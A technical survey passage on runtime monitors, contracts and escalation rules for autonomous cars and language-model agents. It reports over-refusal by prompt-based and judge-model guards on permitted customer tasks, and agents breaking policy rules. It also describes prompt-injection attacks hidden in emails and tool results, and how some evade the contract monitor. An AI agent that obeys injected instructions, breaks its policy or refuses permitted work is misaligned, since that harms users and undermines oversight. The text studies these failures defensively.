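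The three crashes without a failed part revealed a mistake in the framework. Another vehicle changing lanes hit the car from behind and dragged it forward. The simulator's crash sensor recorded this as a crash into a vehicle in front, although no corner of the other vehicle was ahead of the car. The engineers had proved that the parts' contracts refine the whole car's contract, so they knew that a crash without a failed part pointed to an error in the set-up. Without that proof, they might have looked for the fault in InterFuser.

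Goyal and colleagues attribute all the violations by the surroundings to vehicles that cut in or hit the car from behind. No such violation occurs in the final stretches, so they conclude that their assumptions about the surroundings were correct. The absence of violations is weak evidence for this. The contract that failed in 146 runs applies only while the car is not in danger, and the car is in danger throughout every final stretch, so this contract cannot fail there. The other two apply only while the gap is longer than the braking distance, which was true at any point in only one of the 62 stretches, so all three contracts held vacuously in the other 61.

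In those 61 crashes, then, the car was already closer than its full braking distance when the final stretch began. Earlier braking might have helped, and so might late braking if the vehicle in front was still moving. Still, a perception error during the final stretch did not necessarily cause the crash. To find out whether it did, the engineers would have to repeat the run with the error corrected and see whether the car still crashes.

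The short range of perception also makes blame harder to assign. The monitors treat a vehicle as "ahead" only within InterFuser's 20-metre range. At the study's braking rate of 4.6 m/s², a car travelling faster than 13.6 m/s needs more than 20 metres to stop. At such speeds, the gap would already be too short when a stationary vehicle entered the monitored range, and the monitors would record a violation by the surroundings. Under a perception contract that specified the required range, the same event would count as a violation by perception.

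### Violations as warnings

Perception broke its contract in 169 runs. Only 62 runs ended in a crash, so in at least 107 runs the network made a serious error but the car did not crash. The engineers would have missed these runs if they had studied only crashes.

Crashes were roughly ten times as common in runs with a perception violation as in runs without one. Between 58 and 62 of the 169 runs with a violation crashed (34 to 37%), compared with at most 4 of the 119 runs without one (3%). Part of this difference may come from the traffic, since a vehicle that cuts in close to the car can cause both a position error and a crash.

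These numbers do not show that a monitor could have prevented the crashes. Goyal and colleagues do not report how long before each crash the first violation occurred, and a warning half a second before impact would be nearly useless. They also did not count violations in dangerous stretches that ended safely. If perception also errs in most of those, a violation during danger is a poor predictor of a crash. The traffic situations came from a search for varied positions around the car, so the crash rate is not an estimate of the rate on a real highway.

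Attribution depends heavily on the simulator's exact positions. On the road, another sensor has to supply the reference positions, and its error would turn any verdict close to the 2-metre limit into "undecided". The simulated images may also lack the glare, dirt and unusual vehicles that cause errors on real roads.

Even with ground truth, the contracts could not show whether the weather caused a perception error. Goyal and colleagues included no assumptions about operating conditions in the contracts for the car's components, so an error caused by heavy rain would count against perception. *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, their later and longer study of the simulation method, also uses CARLA. Tests on a closed track could provide some of the missing evidence if every vehicle carried precise positioning equipment to measure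 the true distances and testers separately recorded the rain, light and state of the lens.

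## From a violation to escalation

*Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) separates runtime verification, in which a monitor observes a system and reports violations, from runtime enforcement, which intervenes to prevent them. A monitor's verdict alone does not slow a car down, so a car that intervenes also needs rules, fixed in advance, for responding to each verdict.

### Trigger rules

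A trigger is a rule that maps a verdict, a margin and a duration to a response. The table gives possible triggers for the camera network, whose position error must fall to 2 metres or less within half a second of a vehicle coming within 40 metres. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Verdict and margin | Duration | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee holds, by less than 0.5 m | 5 s | Log it and take 30 images a second instead of 10 |
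| Guarantee violated by less than 1 m | One check | Run a second detector |
| Guarantee violated by less than 1 m | 2 s | Limit the speed to 10 m/s |
| Guarantee violated by 1 m or more, or no report at all | One check | Hand the brakes to the radar-based fallback |
| Assumption violated or undecided | 1 s | Limit the speed to 10 m/s and wash the lens |
| Lens self-test still fails after three washes | None | Call an operator and stop in a safe place |

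If several rules apply at once, the car takes the most restrictive response. The table lists a missing report separately because it has no position error and therefore no margin. Omitting this case could leave the worst failure without a response.

STL can also express the duration. The formula H[0, 0.2] (e > 2) is true when the position error e has been above 2 metres throughout the last 0.2 seconds. Yamaguchi and colleagues put the tolerance into the requirement instead. Their household robot may have a large position error for up to 5 seconds, because they expect small errors that do no immediate harm. Putting the duration in the trigger has the advantage of keeping the short violations in the log.

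*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar scheme for AI systems that run supply chains, hospitals and power grids. A single threshold breach restricts the system's actions, persistent breaches switch it to a conservative policy, and in a sustained high-risk state a human must authorize each commitment. This order suits a warehouse, where problems develop over hours or weeks. In a car, the fallback has to act before there is time to consult a human, who decides afterwards.

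*Agents as Software* (2026) recommends repair or replanning for recoverable violations, such as a decision based on stale data. It recommends aborting, escalating or restarting once a violation has passed the point of no return, as when an agent has already paid a refund. For the car travelling at 15 m/s, that point is a gap of 22.5 metres. Braking at a shorter gap is still worthwhile because it makes the collision slower.

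### Responses, from logging to stopping

**Logging** gives engineers a record they need later, but it doesn't protect anyone during the current drive. Dai and colleagues would log every escalation with the system's state, the trigger, the action and the reason for it.

**More intensive monitoring** means faster sampling, a second model or human review. Going from 10 to 30 images a second shortens the longest wait for the next image from 0.1 to 0.03 seconds, which saves about a metre of travel at 15 m/s. A second detector that needs five times the computing power of the first would add 500% to the load if it ran on every image. Running it only on the 2% of images flagged by a lightweight check would add 10%, but it would never examine the other 98%. If the lightweight check flags 90% of the network's mistakes and the second detector confirms 95% of those, together they catch 85.5%.

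The second detector may also make the same mistakes as the first. Dai and colleagues call one AI model a weak check on another, because the two often share training data and blind spots. A radar or laser reading is usually a better check on a camera-based detector than a second network processing the same image. Human review takes seconds at best, so it suits refunds and recorded drives but is too slow for braking.

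**Tighter limits** keep the learned component in use but reduce the harm it can do. At 10 m/s the car stops in 10 metres instead of 22.5. For a customer-service agent, the equivalent is a lower refund limit.

A fallback need not do everything the learned component did. The radar brake can stop the car but can't drive it to its destination, so someone still has to decide what happens next. This is the best point to ask a human, because the fallback keeps the car safe while the person decides.

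Stopping after a violation can create a new hazard. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that an immediate stop is dangerous for a robot that is balancing, carrying a load or in physical contact with someone, and that the right response may be a minimum-risk transition that depends on the task. A car that stops in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle that every following car has to detect. Its last response should therefore be to leave the lane and then stop, whenever the remaining sensors allow it.

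### Failed assumptions and failed guarantees

The immediate response to a violation depends mainly on the danger. The separate verdicts on the assumption and the guarantee determine what must happen before the network is used again.

| Assumption | Guarantee | Immediate response | Before the network returns to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated | Holds | Slow down | Clean the lens or leave the fog |
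| Violated | Violated | Fallback | Clean the lens or leave the fog, then test the network |
| Holds | Violated | Fallback | Engineers examine the failure |
| Undecided | Either | As if the assumption had failed | Restore the missing measurement |

The third row is the most serious for the rest of the fleet. The network missed a vehicle through a clean lens, so washing the lens cannot fix the problem. Other cars with the same network may miss the same kind of vehicle, and the engineers may need to lower the speed limit for all these cars.

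A failed assumption often leaves more time to respond than a failed guarantee, because it can be detected while the road is still empty. If the lens fails its self-test with nothing ahead, the car can slow from 15 to 10 m/s at a gentle 1 m/s², which takes 5 seconds and 62.5 metres. An engineer who triggers escalation only on failed guarantees loses this early warning. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* makes a related distinction between a local violation, which the system can handle by restricting one action, and a severe assumption failure, which may require a transfer to the safe controller.

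### Simplex and runtime assurance

A runtime-assurance design lets a system use a component that nobody has verified, as long as something verified can take over in time. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which has a high-performance controller, a simple verified controller, a monitor and a switch. At every check it goes through these steps:

1. The high-performance controller, here the camera network and planner, proposes a command.
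2. The monitor works out whether the verified controller could still keep the car safe if it took over at the next check.
3. If it could, the switch lets the command through.
4. If it could not, the switch gives control to the verified controller now.
5. The verified controller stays in charge until a separate rule allows a return.

Step 2 has to look ahead. Suppose the monitor checks the gap every 0.1 seconds and the brakes act 0.2 seconds after a switch. At 15 m/s, the car covers 1.5 metres before the next check and 3 metres before the brakes act, and then needs 22.5 metres to stop. The planner can therefore keep control only while the gap is more than 27 metres. A monitor that waited until the gap had fallen to 22.5 metres would switch too late. For more complicated movements, the monitor can use real-time reachability, which calculates all the states the system could reach in the next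 moments.

A shield is a milder alternative to the switch. It changes or rejects only the unacceptable command and leaves the learned controller running. If the planner commands 17 m/s where the limit is 15, the shield passes on 15. Designers can combine the two, using a shield for single commands and a switch when they no longer trust the controller at all.

The safety argument for a Simplex design depends on the monitor having an accurate measurement of the gap, though not on the learned controller. If the monitor gets the gap from the camera network, it treats a missed vehicle as empty road and never triggers the switch. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) address this weakness in *Perception Simplex*. They note that earlier Simplex designs for autonomous vehicles handled faults in control and planning but not gross lapses in perception. They examined four fatal crashes with public investigation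 reports. In three, the cars had failed to detect, respectively, a truck, a semi-trailer and a crash barrier's end cushion. In the fourth, the system ignored a pedestrian because its classification of the person had changed.

Bansal and colleagues run a verifiable obstacle detector beside the neural one. It uses LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, and a geometric algorithm called Depth Clustering that separates the points on the ground from those on obstacles. They limit the detector's task to what collision avoidance needs, so it doesn't have to identify what an obstacle is, and an obstacle's height matters only in deciding whether the car can pass underneath. When the detector finds an obstacle that the neural network has missed and a collision is possible, the safety layer takes corrective action.

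Because the algorithm is geometric, an analyst can work out what it will detect. Bansal and colleagues illustrate this with a condition of the form y ≥ ax + b, where y is the obstacle's height, x is its distance, and a and b depend on the LiDAR. If a is 0.004 and b is 0.02 metres, the car detects every obstacle at least 10 centimetres high from 20 metres away. With a half-second delay and braking at 5 m/s², it can stop within 20 metres from at most 11.9 m/s, a speed limit that follows from the sensor and doesn't depend on the neural network.

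Bansal and colleagues found that the design tolerates injected detection faults in a predictable and deterministic way in simulation. Depth Clustering takes only 40 milliseconds per scan on one core of an embedded processor, so the check fits comfortably within a braking deadline. The guarantee assumes that messages between the layers always arrive on time and intact, and it covers obstacles that the network misses but not every other perception error. The LiDAR model also applies only under certain conditions, which a car would need to monitor as assumptions.

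### The time left to respond

The car is travelling at 15 m/s when the stationary vehicle comes within 40 metres. The monitor can confirm a missed report only after the half-second deadline has passed, when 32.5 metres remain. Stopping takes 22.5 metres, which leaves 10 metres, or 0.67 seconds, before braking must start. Everything between the verdict and the brakes, including the trigger, the switch and the build-up of brake pressure, must fit into that time.

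| Situation | Distance the car can count on | Time before braking must start |
|---|---|---|
| Violation confirmed after 0.5 s | 32.5 m | 0.67 s |
| The same, with a 2 m position error | 30.5 m | 0.53 s |
| The trigger waits for two more checks | 29.5 m | 0.47 s |
| Both | 27.5 m | 0.33 s |

An automatic brake can meet these deadlines, but a human driver cannot. In driving-simulator experiments, drivers taking over from an automated car typically need two to three seconds, and longer if they are busy with something else. In 2.5 seconds the car covers 37.5 metres, so it would hit the vehicle at full speed before an average driver had reacted. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues more generally that human intervention offers little protection when a deviation is detected too late or the operator lacks the information, time or authority to act.

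A designer who still wants the human to brake must increase the detection range or lower the speed. With 3 seconds for the takeover and half a second for the verdict, a car at 15 m/s must detect the vehicle from 75 metres. With the existing 40-metre range, the car could travel at no more than 9 m/s, or about 33 km/h. These figures assume that the driver takes over within 3 seconds, but a safety case must also cover slower drivers. A person can contribute more safely to decisions with longer deadlines, such as whether to continue a journey after the lens has failed its self-test.

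### False alarms

Suppose the monitor makes ten checks a second and raises a false alarm on 1 check in 100,000. It makes 36,000 checks an hour, so the car gets a false alarm about every 2.8 hours. If real violations occur once every 1,000 hours and the monitor catches all of them, about 1 alarm in 360 is real. To make half of the alarms real, the engineers would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to 1 in 36 million checks.

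Having only 1 real alarm in 360 is acceptable if an alarm just starts a second detector. It is unacceptable if an alarm makes the car brake hard, because a car that brakes for no reason every three hours will eventually be hit from behind. The two responses can be combined so that the car brakes only when the second detector confirms the alarm. If that detector is independent, dismisses 99% of the false alarms and confirms every real one, 0.0036 false alarms an hour remain and more than 1 in 5 of the confirmed alarms are real.

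Field results can look much better than this. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that follow packaged instructions called skills. Over 216 runs, the monitor raised 44 alerts, of which 34 were real violations. This share was high partly because violations were common, occurring in roughly one run in six. If each alert concerned a different run, the monitor wrongly flagged 10 of the other 182 runs, or 5.5%. Where only 1 run in 1,000 breaks a rule, the same 5.5% would produce about 55 false alerts for each real one. Engineers therefore need to know how common violations are before they use a monitor's results in one setting to predict its results in another.

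A common way to reduce false alarms is to wait for three violations in a row before escalating. If false alarms were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 1 in 10¹⁵, or one false alarm in about 3 million years of driving. No real monitor will achieve that, because successive images resemble each other. A shadow that looks like a vehicle in one image will probably still look like one a tenth of a second later.

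In the next table, the share of checks falsely flagged stays at 1 in 100,000, while the chance that a false alarm repeats at the next check varies. Consecutive false alarms count as one episode.

| Chance of a repeat | Episodes per hour, no waiting | Episodes per hour, three in a row | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (independent) | 0.36 | 0.000000000036 | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.045 | 75% |
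| 90% | 0.036 | 0.029 | 19% |

When false alarms are strongly correlated, waiting for three alarms in a row removes only a fifth of them. The two extra checks still take 0.2 seconds, during which the vehicle travels 3 metres. The rule also ignores real violations that last for only one or two checks. If the monitor has a 90% chance of detecting a real violation at each check, independently of the others, the first three checks all detect it only 73% of the time. Otherwise, escalation takes longer.

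Engineers can recover part of the lost distance by starting a mild response at the first violation. If the car brakes at 2 m/s² during the 0.2-second wait, it has slowed to 14.6 m/s when full braking begins and stops 1.2 metres earlier than it would have otherwise. In a false alarm, passengers then feel only a slight tug, which they will tolerate far more often than an emergency stop.

Dai and colleagues recommend setting thresholds by explicitly weighing missed detections, false alarms, delay and human reviewers' workload against one another. No setting is best on all four, so engineers should record why they chose theirs.

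### Returning to normal operation

A system that returns to the learned component as soon as the violation ends may switch back and forth many times a minute. The usual remedy is to set a stricter condition for returning to the learned component than for leaving it. For example, the fallback could take over when the margin falls below zero and hand back control only after the margin has stayed above 1 metre for some time.

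The length of the wait determines how well the rule separates a healthy network from a failing one. If violations come at random, a network that breaks its guarantee every 5 seconds on average in fog has a 14% chance of getting through 10 seconds without a violation, but only a 0.2% chance of getting through 30. A healthy network with one false alarm every 2.8 hours gets through 30 seconds without a violation 99.7% of the time.

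These figures apply only if the network has something to detect. On an empty road the guarantee holds vacuously, so 30 seconds without a violation are no evidence that the network works. The return rule should count only time when a vehicle is in range, or it should require a self-test. While the fallback controls the car, the network can keep running, and the monitor can compare the network's reports with the radar's.

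The opposite mistake is a fallback that never ends. In LTL, a "false" verdict on an "always" requirement is final, so the trigger "use the fallback while the verdict is false" would keep the car in fallback permanently after one missed deadline. Engineers can avoid this by giving each vehicle or time window its own verdict, or by using a monitor with a reset, like the one from Cimatti and colleagues. A permanent halt is sometimes right, for example when the network has missed a vehicle in perfect conditions, but engineers should choose it deliberately.

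### Weakening a requirement for a while

In fog, the camera network may be unable to meet its normal guarantee. Instead of switching the network off, the car could hold it to a weaker guarantee and drive more slowly. Suppose the normal requirement is G(d ≤ 40 → F[0, 0.5] (e ≤ 2)), and the fog version is

G(d ≤ 25 → F[0, 1] (e ≤ 4)).

The network now has to locate a vehicle only once it is within 25 metres, with a delay of at most one second and a position error of at most 4 metres. At 15 m/s, the car would need 22.5 metres for braking, 15 for the delay and 4 for the position error, or 41.5 in total. At 10 m/s it needs 10 + 10 + 4 = 24 metres, so the weaker guarantee is enough. The speed limit must take effect before the weaker guarantee does, since otherwise the car could be going too fast to stop within 25 metres.

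*Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (2024) treats performance loss and recovery as changes to the requirements. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) applies degradation to the restricted temporal-logic contracts that Pacti also handles. A weakened requirement keeps the system more useful than a fallback does, and the monitor can still check something meaningful in conditions where the original contract guarantees nothing.

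Any system can satisfy its requirements if it may weaken them far enough, so some requirements, such as not touching the vehicle ahead, should never change. For the others, engineers can prepare a short list of weaker versions in advance and prove for each that the car remains safe at the matching speed. At run time, the car only chooses from this list. A weakened requirement also needs an end condition, such as a visibility reading above 60 metres for a minute, so that the fog version doesn't stay in force after the fog clears.

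### Failures that monitor and fallback share

The running example has this kind of flaw because the monitor and the fallback brake both rely on radar to detect a vehicle ahead. If the radar misses a motorcycle, the monitor reports no violation, and the fallback cannot detect the motorcycle either.

Suppose the camera network and the radar each miss 1 vehicle in 1,000. If their misses were independent, 1 vehicle in a million would go undetected by both. If the radar instead misses a tenth of the vehicles that the camera misses, perhaps because both have trouble with narrow vehicles in heavy rain, 1 vehicle in 10,000 goes undetected, a hundred times as many.

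Duplicating a component does not solve this because, as Bansal and colleagues explain, copies protect against random faults but not against faults in the algorithm, which every copy has. They favour functional redundancy, in which different methods or sensors do the same job, but their own safety layer still relies on LiDAR, and they leave using several sensor types for later work. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that redundant components may be connected in less obvious ways, through shared software, communication, calibration or power. An engineer can look for these connections by listing everything that the monitor, the switch and the fallback each need to work. If an item on all three lists fails, it can disable the whole protection at once.

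### How practitioners handle violations

*On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) asked developers how their systems respond to violations and errors in autonomous components. Thirty-four people responded, and each could choose several answers.

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Notify a human operator | 30% |
| Hand control to a human operator | 20% |
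| Autonomous action | 16% |
| Autonomous response and adaptation of the mission | 14% |
| Treat it like a system failure | 14% |
| Take control away from the human operator | 3% |

The paper presents these figures as percentages of respondents, but they are more likely to be shares of all the answers given, because they add up to almost 100% even though people could choose more than one answer. If so, half of the answers involve telling a human or giving a human control.

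The survey supports only modest conclusions. The data come from April to June 2019, although the paper appeared in 2025, and Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues are now repeating the survey. In the full survey, 40% of respondents worked in the space industry, where a spacecraft operator may have hours to consider a notification, and only 9% worked in the automotive industry. Only 12% of the autonomous components used machine learning. The answers also don't show how well any of the responses worked.

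### Responsible people and deadlines

Escalation to a human works only if someone is available to receive it. At the false-alarm rate above, a fleet of 1,000 cars produces 360 false alarms and 1 real violation an hour. If each alarm takes two minutes to review, twelve people would be busy all the time, and they would still fall behind because alarms arrive irregularly. In the standard queueing model for a single reviewer, with random arrivals and review times, an alarm waits 8 minutes on average if the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and 38 minutes at 95%.

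Recent proposals therefore include the human response in the contract. Dai and colleagues would expand a system's autonomy only when each safety property has a measurable signal, a response chosen in advance and a named owner for the escalation. Zabolotnii's more detailed "runtime assurance contract", proposed in *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), specifies an accountable role, an owner for the fallback, a response deadline and limits on the reviewers' queue and workload. If no qualified reviewer can answer in time, the system must defer the action or stop, and it may never treat silence as approval.

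The contract also contains mandatory checks, called gates, which can pass, fail or remain unknown. An action can proceed only if every applicable gate passes. After a failure, the system may retry a limited number of times, switch to another component, escalate, defer or stop. In Zabolotnii's example, an agent prepares a medication order from an out-of-date list of medicines. The agent must first refresh the list, and a clinician must then approve the order by the deadline. The approval lapses if the order or the data behind it change before the agent acts.

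Zabolotnii contrasts this with adding up risk scores and refusing the action only when the sum reaches a threshold. A published example uses weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 with a threshold of 0.6, so no single failed check can stop an action. He proves that, for yes-or-no signals that can each occur alone, the sum gives the same decisions as separate gates exactly when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. For the car, this is an argument against using a single safety score, in which a clean lens could offset a missing report.

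Zabolotnii tested the rules on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposes to change files. With the published weights, the score let through 56 of the 63 changes that the policy should have blocked, while the gates let through none. A score with a well-chosen threshold did exactly as well as the gates. A language model that had not seen the gates then wrote 124 new cases, including 79 faulty changes, and the gates let through 35 of the 79. After Zabolotnii set aside cases that the detectors were never meant to catch and two errors in the test set-up, the gates still let through 16 of 62 faulty changes. The well-tuned score missed the same 16, because no rule for combining signals can respond to a fault that no detector reports.

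The evidence for the human part of the contract is weaker. In 18 short scenarios that Zabolotnii wrote himself, the full contract always made the intended decision, and a version that assumed a reviewer was always available did so in 16. In a later test with 72 simulated attempts to merge code, the contract's decisions matched those of two AI judges every time, but so did those of an ordinary program with the same information. None of those attempts was delayed by an unavailable reviewer. Zabolotnii also warns that blocking on every failed or unknown check can do harm, for example by delaying medical care, and he did not measure that harm in a deployed system.

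## Contracts for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts through tools, which are programs that look up an order, issue a refund or send an email. The model writes text, and the software around it turns some of that text into tool calls. The agent's trace is its sequence of calls. Its environment consists of the user, the results that the tools return and any other agents it works with.

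Such an agent is much easier to monitor than the car in two ways. The software around the agent has an exact record of every refund call and its amount, while the car has no ground truth for whether its camera network missed a vehicle. The software can also hold a tool call until the monitor has checked it, so a forbidden refund can be stopped before any money moves, whereas a car keeps moving while its monitor waits for data. Monitoring an agent is still hard because it mostly reads and writes ordinary text, and no simple test can establish what a text means.

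### How ContrAgent checks a call

ContrAgent, which *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* introduced in September 2026, puts a monitor between an agent and its tools. It works in five steps:

1. Engineers write contracts with a fixed set of predicates, which are true-or-false tests. Some test for an event or a pattern, such as "the agent calls the refund tool". Others compare a number with a limit, such as the amount of a refund or the number of transfers so far.
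2. Each contract has an assumption and a guarantee in LTLf. The assumption may use only predicates that the environment decides, such as tool results and permissions. The guarantee may also use predicates about the agent's own calls.
3. When the agent proposes a call, the monitor evaluates the predicates and updates two separate checkers, one for the assumption and one for the guarantee. Each checker distinguishes a final violation from a provisional one.
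4. The two results together give the contract one of three values.
5. If the call would permanently violate the contract, the monitor blocks it, redirects it to a safe alternative or escalates to a human, depending on what the engineers chose for that contract. The agent receives a message that explains the refusal and can suggest what to do instead.

| Value | During the session | At the end of the session |
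|---|---|---|
| IDLE | The assumption has failed for good | The assumption is false |
| FAIL | The guarantee has failed for good, and the assumption has not | The assumption is true and the guarantee is false |
| ACTIVE | Neither has failed for good | Both are true |

During a session, ACTIVE can mean the agent still has something to do. If a contract requires a confirmation after every refund, the value stays ACTIVE while a refund is still unconfirmed. When the session is about to end, ContrAgent prompts the agent to send any missing confirmation, and the value becomes FAIL if the agent does not.

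The assumption takes precedence, so FAIL can later change to IDLE. Suppose an engineer evaluates a recorded session in which the agent issued an improper refund at step 3 and the policy service returned invalid data at step 9. If the contract assumes that all the service's data are valid, its final value is IDLE rather than FAIL, even though the invalid data did not cause the improper refund. The engineer should therefore keep the value at each step as well as the final one.

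### A $50 refund and a $42 limit

One contract in the paper requires an approval, forbids refunds before it and limits each refund to $42. Its assumption is "true", which cannot fail, and its guarantee amounts to

(¬refund U approval) ∧ G(refund → amount ≤ 42).

The paper works through a single call, in which the agent proposes a $50 refund after the approval. The table shows that call as part of a longer session.

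| Proposed call | Approval so far | Amount within limit | Value with this call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | No | Does not apply | ACTIVE | The call runs |
| Refund $30 | No | Yes | FAIL | The monitor blocks it |
| Request and obtain approval | Yes | Does not apply | ACTIVE | The call runs |
| Refund $50 | Yes | No | FAIL | The monitor blocks it |
| Refund $42 | Yes | Yes | ACTIVE | The call runs |

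When the monitor blocks a call, it removes the call from the trace, so the contract returns to ACTIVE and the agent can try again. The formula uses ordinary "until" instead of weak "until", so a session in which a customer only asks about opening hours ends in FAIL.

### Harms that no single call reveals

The contract limits each refund but not their sum. An agent can pay out $84 by issuing two refunds of $42, and both calls pass. An engineer could add a rule that allows at most one refund per session, but ContrAgent's counters reset each session. A customer who opens five conversations could still collect five refunds unless another system tracks the total.

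The paper lists four kinds of violation in which every call looks legitimate by itself:

- a refund before the required policy check;
- a change to a file after a money-laundering check that should have frozen it;
- a third transfer where the limit is two;
- a message sent after the agent read untrusted content, without a new confirmation.

ContrAgent caught an example of each of the four violations and raised no alarm on sessions that followed the rules. A guard that examines each call separately cannot catch any of them. The traces were minimal and written for this test, so they show what the logic can express but not how often such violations occur.

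In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) make the agent prove that each call keeps the contract. In their example, a travel agency's agent may commit at most €2,000 of a family's money. Before each booking, the agent must prove that the total stays within the budget in every case that the model of the booking tool allows. A program called the Airlock works out the statement to be proved, checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. If the agent has already committed €1,700 and a payment tool may add a fee of up to €15, no correct proof exists for a €290 payment, because the total could reach €2,005. The agent can't exceed the budget by splitting its spending into smaller payments, because each proof covers the total.

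Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds throughout the run even if the agent is malicious. The proof assumes that the tool models cover everything the tools can do. Some clauses need a judgement, and for these the parties appoint an "expert", such as a language model with a fixed prompt, whose verdict counts as the truth. In the travel example, the expert rates hotels from photos and reviews, and the agent may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. Fake reviews could therefore lead the agent to book the family a bad hotel without breaking the contract.

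### Rules in a prompt, a second model or a contract

SOPBench is a set of customer-service tasks in seven settings, including a bank, a hotel and a library. Each task comes with a written procedure that permits or forbids the customer's request. The ContrAgent paper ran 40 tasks per setting with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent and repeated each test three times. Success is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks that it did not carry out.

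| Protection | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | None |
| Rules in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent contracts | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The prompt and the second model achieve their safety partly by refusing requests that the procedure permits. This problem grows with the number of rules. On tasks with ten or more rules, the prompt gave 18% success and 84% safety, while the contracts gave 100% for both. On tasks with one or two rules, both gave 100% safety, but the prompt had a higher success rate (87% against 78%), so a company with a very short policy may not need contracts.

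With a weaker agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, safety under the prompt fell from 94% to 45%. Safety under the contracts was still 98%, because their verdicts do not depend on the agent's model. The success rate under the contracts fell from 90% to 68%, since stopping a wrong call does not make the agent choose a right one.

The contracts came from procedure trees that the benchmark also supplied. The test therefore measures how well ContrAgent enforces clear rules, and provides little evidence about contracts that engineers would derive from a vague company policy.

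The contracts did less well on recordings of other agents, catching 75.1% of 5,435 unsafe runs. The paper attributes the missed quarter to requirements that the contracts do not cover. Errors in evaluating the predicates were not the cause, because correcting the most influential predicate raised the figure only to 75.4%. On recordings of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the contracts caught only 54.7% of 95 unsafe runs, yet in the live test with the same model they stopped almost every violation, raising safety from 32% to 98%. The paper does not reconcile these two results, so the 98% needs confirmation on other tasks. False alarms were rare, at under 1% of safe runs for 19 of the 23 models.

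The agent models named in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and the more capable ones broke far fewer rules. The sampled recordings include 417 unsafe runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 14 by GPT-5, so contracts may add less safety to current models on tasks of this kind. Two of the paper's three authors also belong to Sponsio Labs, the company behind the open-source software from which ContrAgent was developed, so independent tests would carry more weight.

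### Instructions hidden in tool results

An attacker can put an instruction such as "forward all invoices to this address" in an email that an agent may read. AgentDojo, a benchmark for such attacks, hides instructions in emails, calendar entries and search results. The ContrAgent paper replayed recorded runs of 22 models and checked each tool call before the point where it ran in the recording. Its contracts treat a value as untrusted if it appeared in a tool result but not in the user's request. They block a call that changes something, such as one that sends an email, if its target is untrusted and outside the set of legitimate targets for the task.

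Across all the models, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 18.0% to 5.3%, and the contracts wrongly blocked 0.8% of legitimate work. However, the set of legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which an agent in real use doesn't have, so the attack success rate in real use is probably higher than 5.3%.

A second variant used contracts mined from the recorded attacks, which lowered the rate to 1.7%. These contracts were tested on the same attacks they were mined from, so the result is, as the paper says, an in-sample diagnostic. It does not show how well the variant would do against new attacks.

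The paper also compares defences for one model, GPT-4o, under AgentDojo's main attack. The rates for the other defences are the benchmark's published ones.

| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed without an attack | Delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 72.6% | None |
| Repeating the user's request | 27.8% | 85.5% | Longer prompt |
| ContrAgent | 11.1% | 71.8% | 0.16 ms |
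| Classifier for injected text | 7.95% | 41.9% | About 50 ms |
| Model that removes unneeded tools | 6.84% | 71.8% | About 500 ms |
| ContrAgent, mined from the attacks | 0.79% | 72.6% | 0.16 ms |

Removing unneeded tools stopped more attacks than the ordinary contracts did, and the agent completed just as many tasks. The contracts were about 3,000 times faster, but a delay of half a second per call is a minor drawback where an attack could cost a lot of money. An engineer can also use both.

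Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some of these distracted the agent from its task, and others changed what it wrote to the user. In the remaining 18%, the attacker steered the agent into a call whose arguments were all legitimate values. An attacker could also exploit how ContrAgent matches values, since it does not track information that the model has reworded.

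### Evaluating recorded sessions

The same contracts can evaluate sessions after they end. The R-Judge benchmark contains 571 recorded sessions, 301 of them unsafe. With contracts derived from the benchmark's own list of risks, ContrAgent found 87.0% of the unsafe sessions, and 97.0% of its alarms were correct. It missed about 39 unsafe sessions and raised about 8 false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the two percentages, was 91.8%, compared with 74.4% for GPT-4o and about 89% for people. AgentAuditor, which uses a language model with a memory of earlier cases, did better than ContrAgent.

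The missed sessions were unsafe because of what the text meant, so a language model could judge those cases in addition to the contracts. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) prove in *Bounded Loops*, a preprint by independent researchers, that if a fixed check and a model must both approve, the model cannot cause extra wrong approvals. It can cause extra refusals, and the second model's 24% success rate on SOPBench shows how many there might be.

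In τ²-bench, agents hold long conversations with customers under a written policy, and the benchmark's score depends only on whether the database is correct at the end. The ContrAgent paper added 37 policy rules that a monitor can check from the tool calls and their order. In the table, the first number in each pair is the share of tasks with a correct outcome in all four attempts, and the second is the share in which the agent also broke none of these rules.

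| Setting | Claude 3.7 | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 59.6% / 0% | 52.6% / 46.5% | 45.6% / 41.2% |
| Airline | 36.0% / 0% | 40.0% / 28.0% | 38.0% / 30.0% |
| Telecom | 25.4% / 0% | 19.3% / 12.3% | 26.3% / 12.3% |

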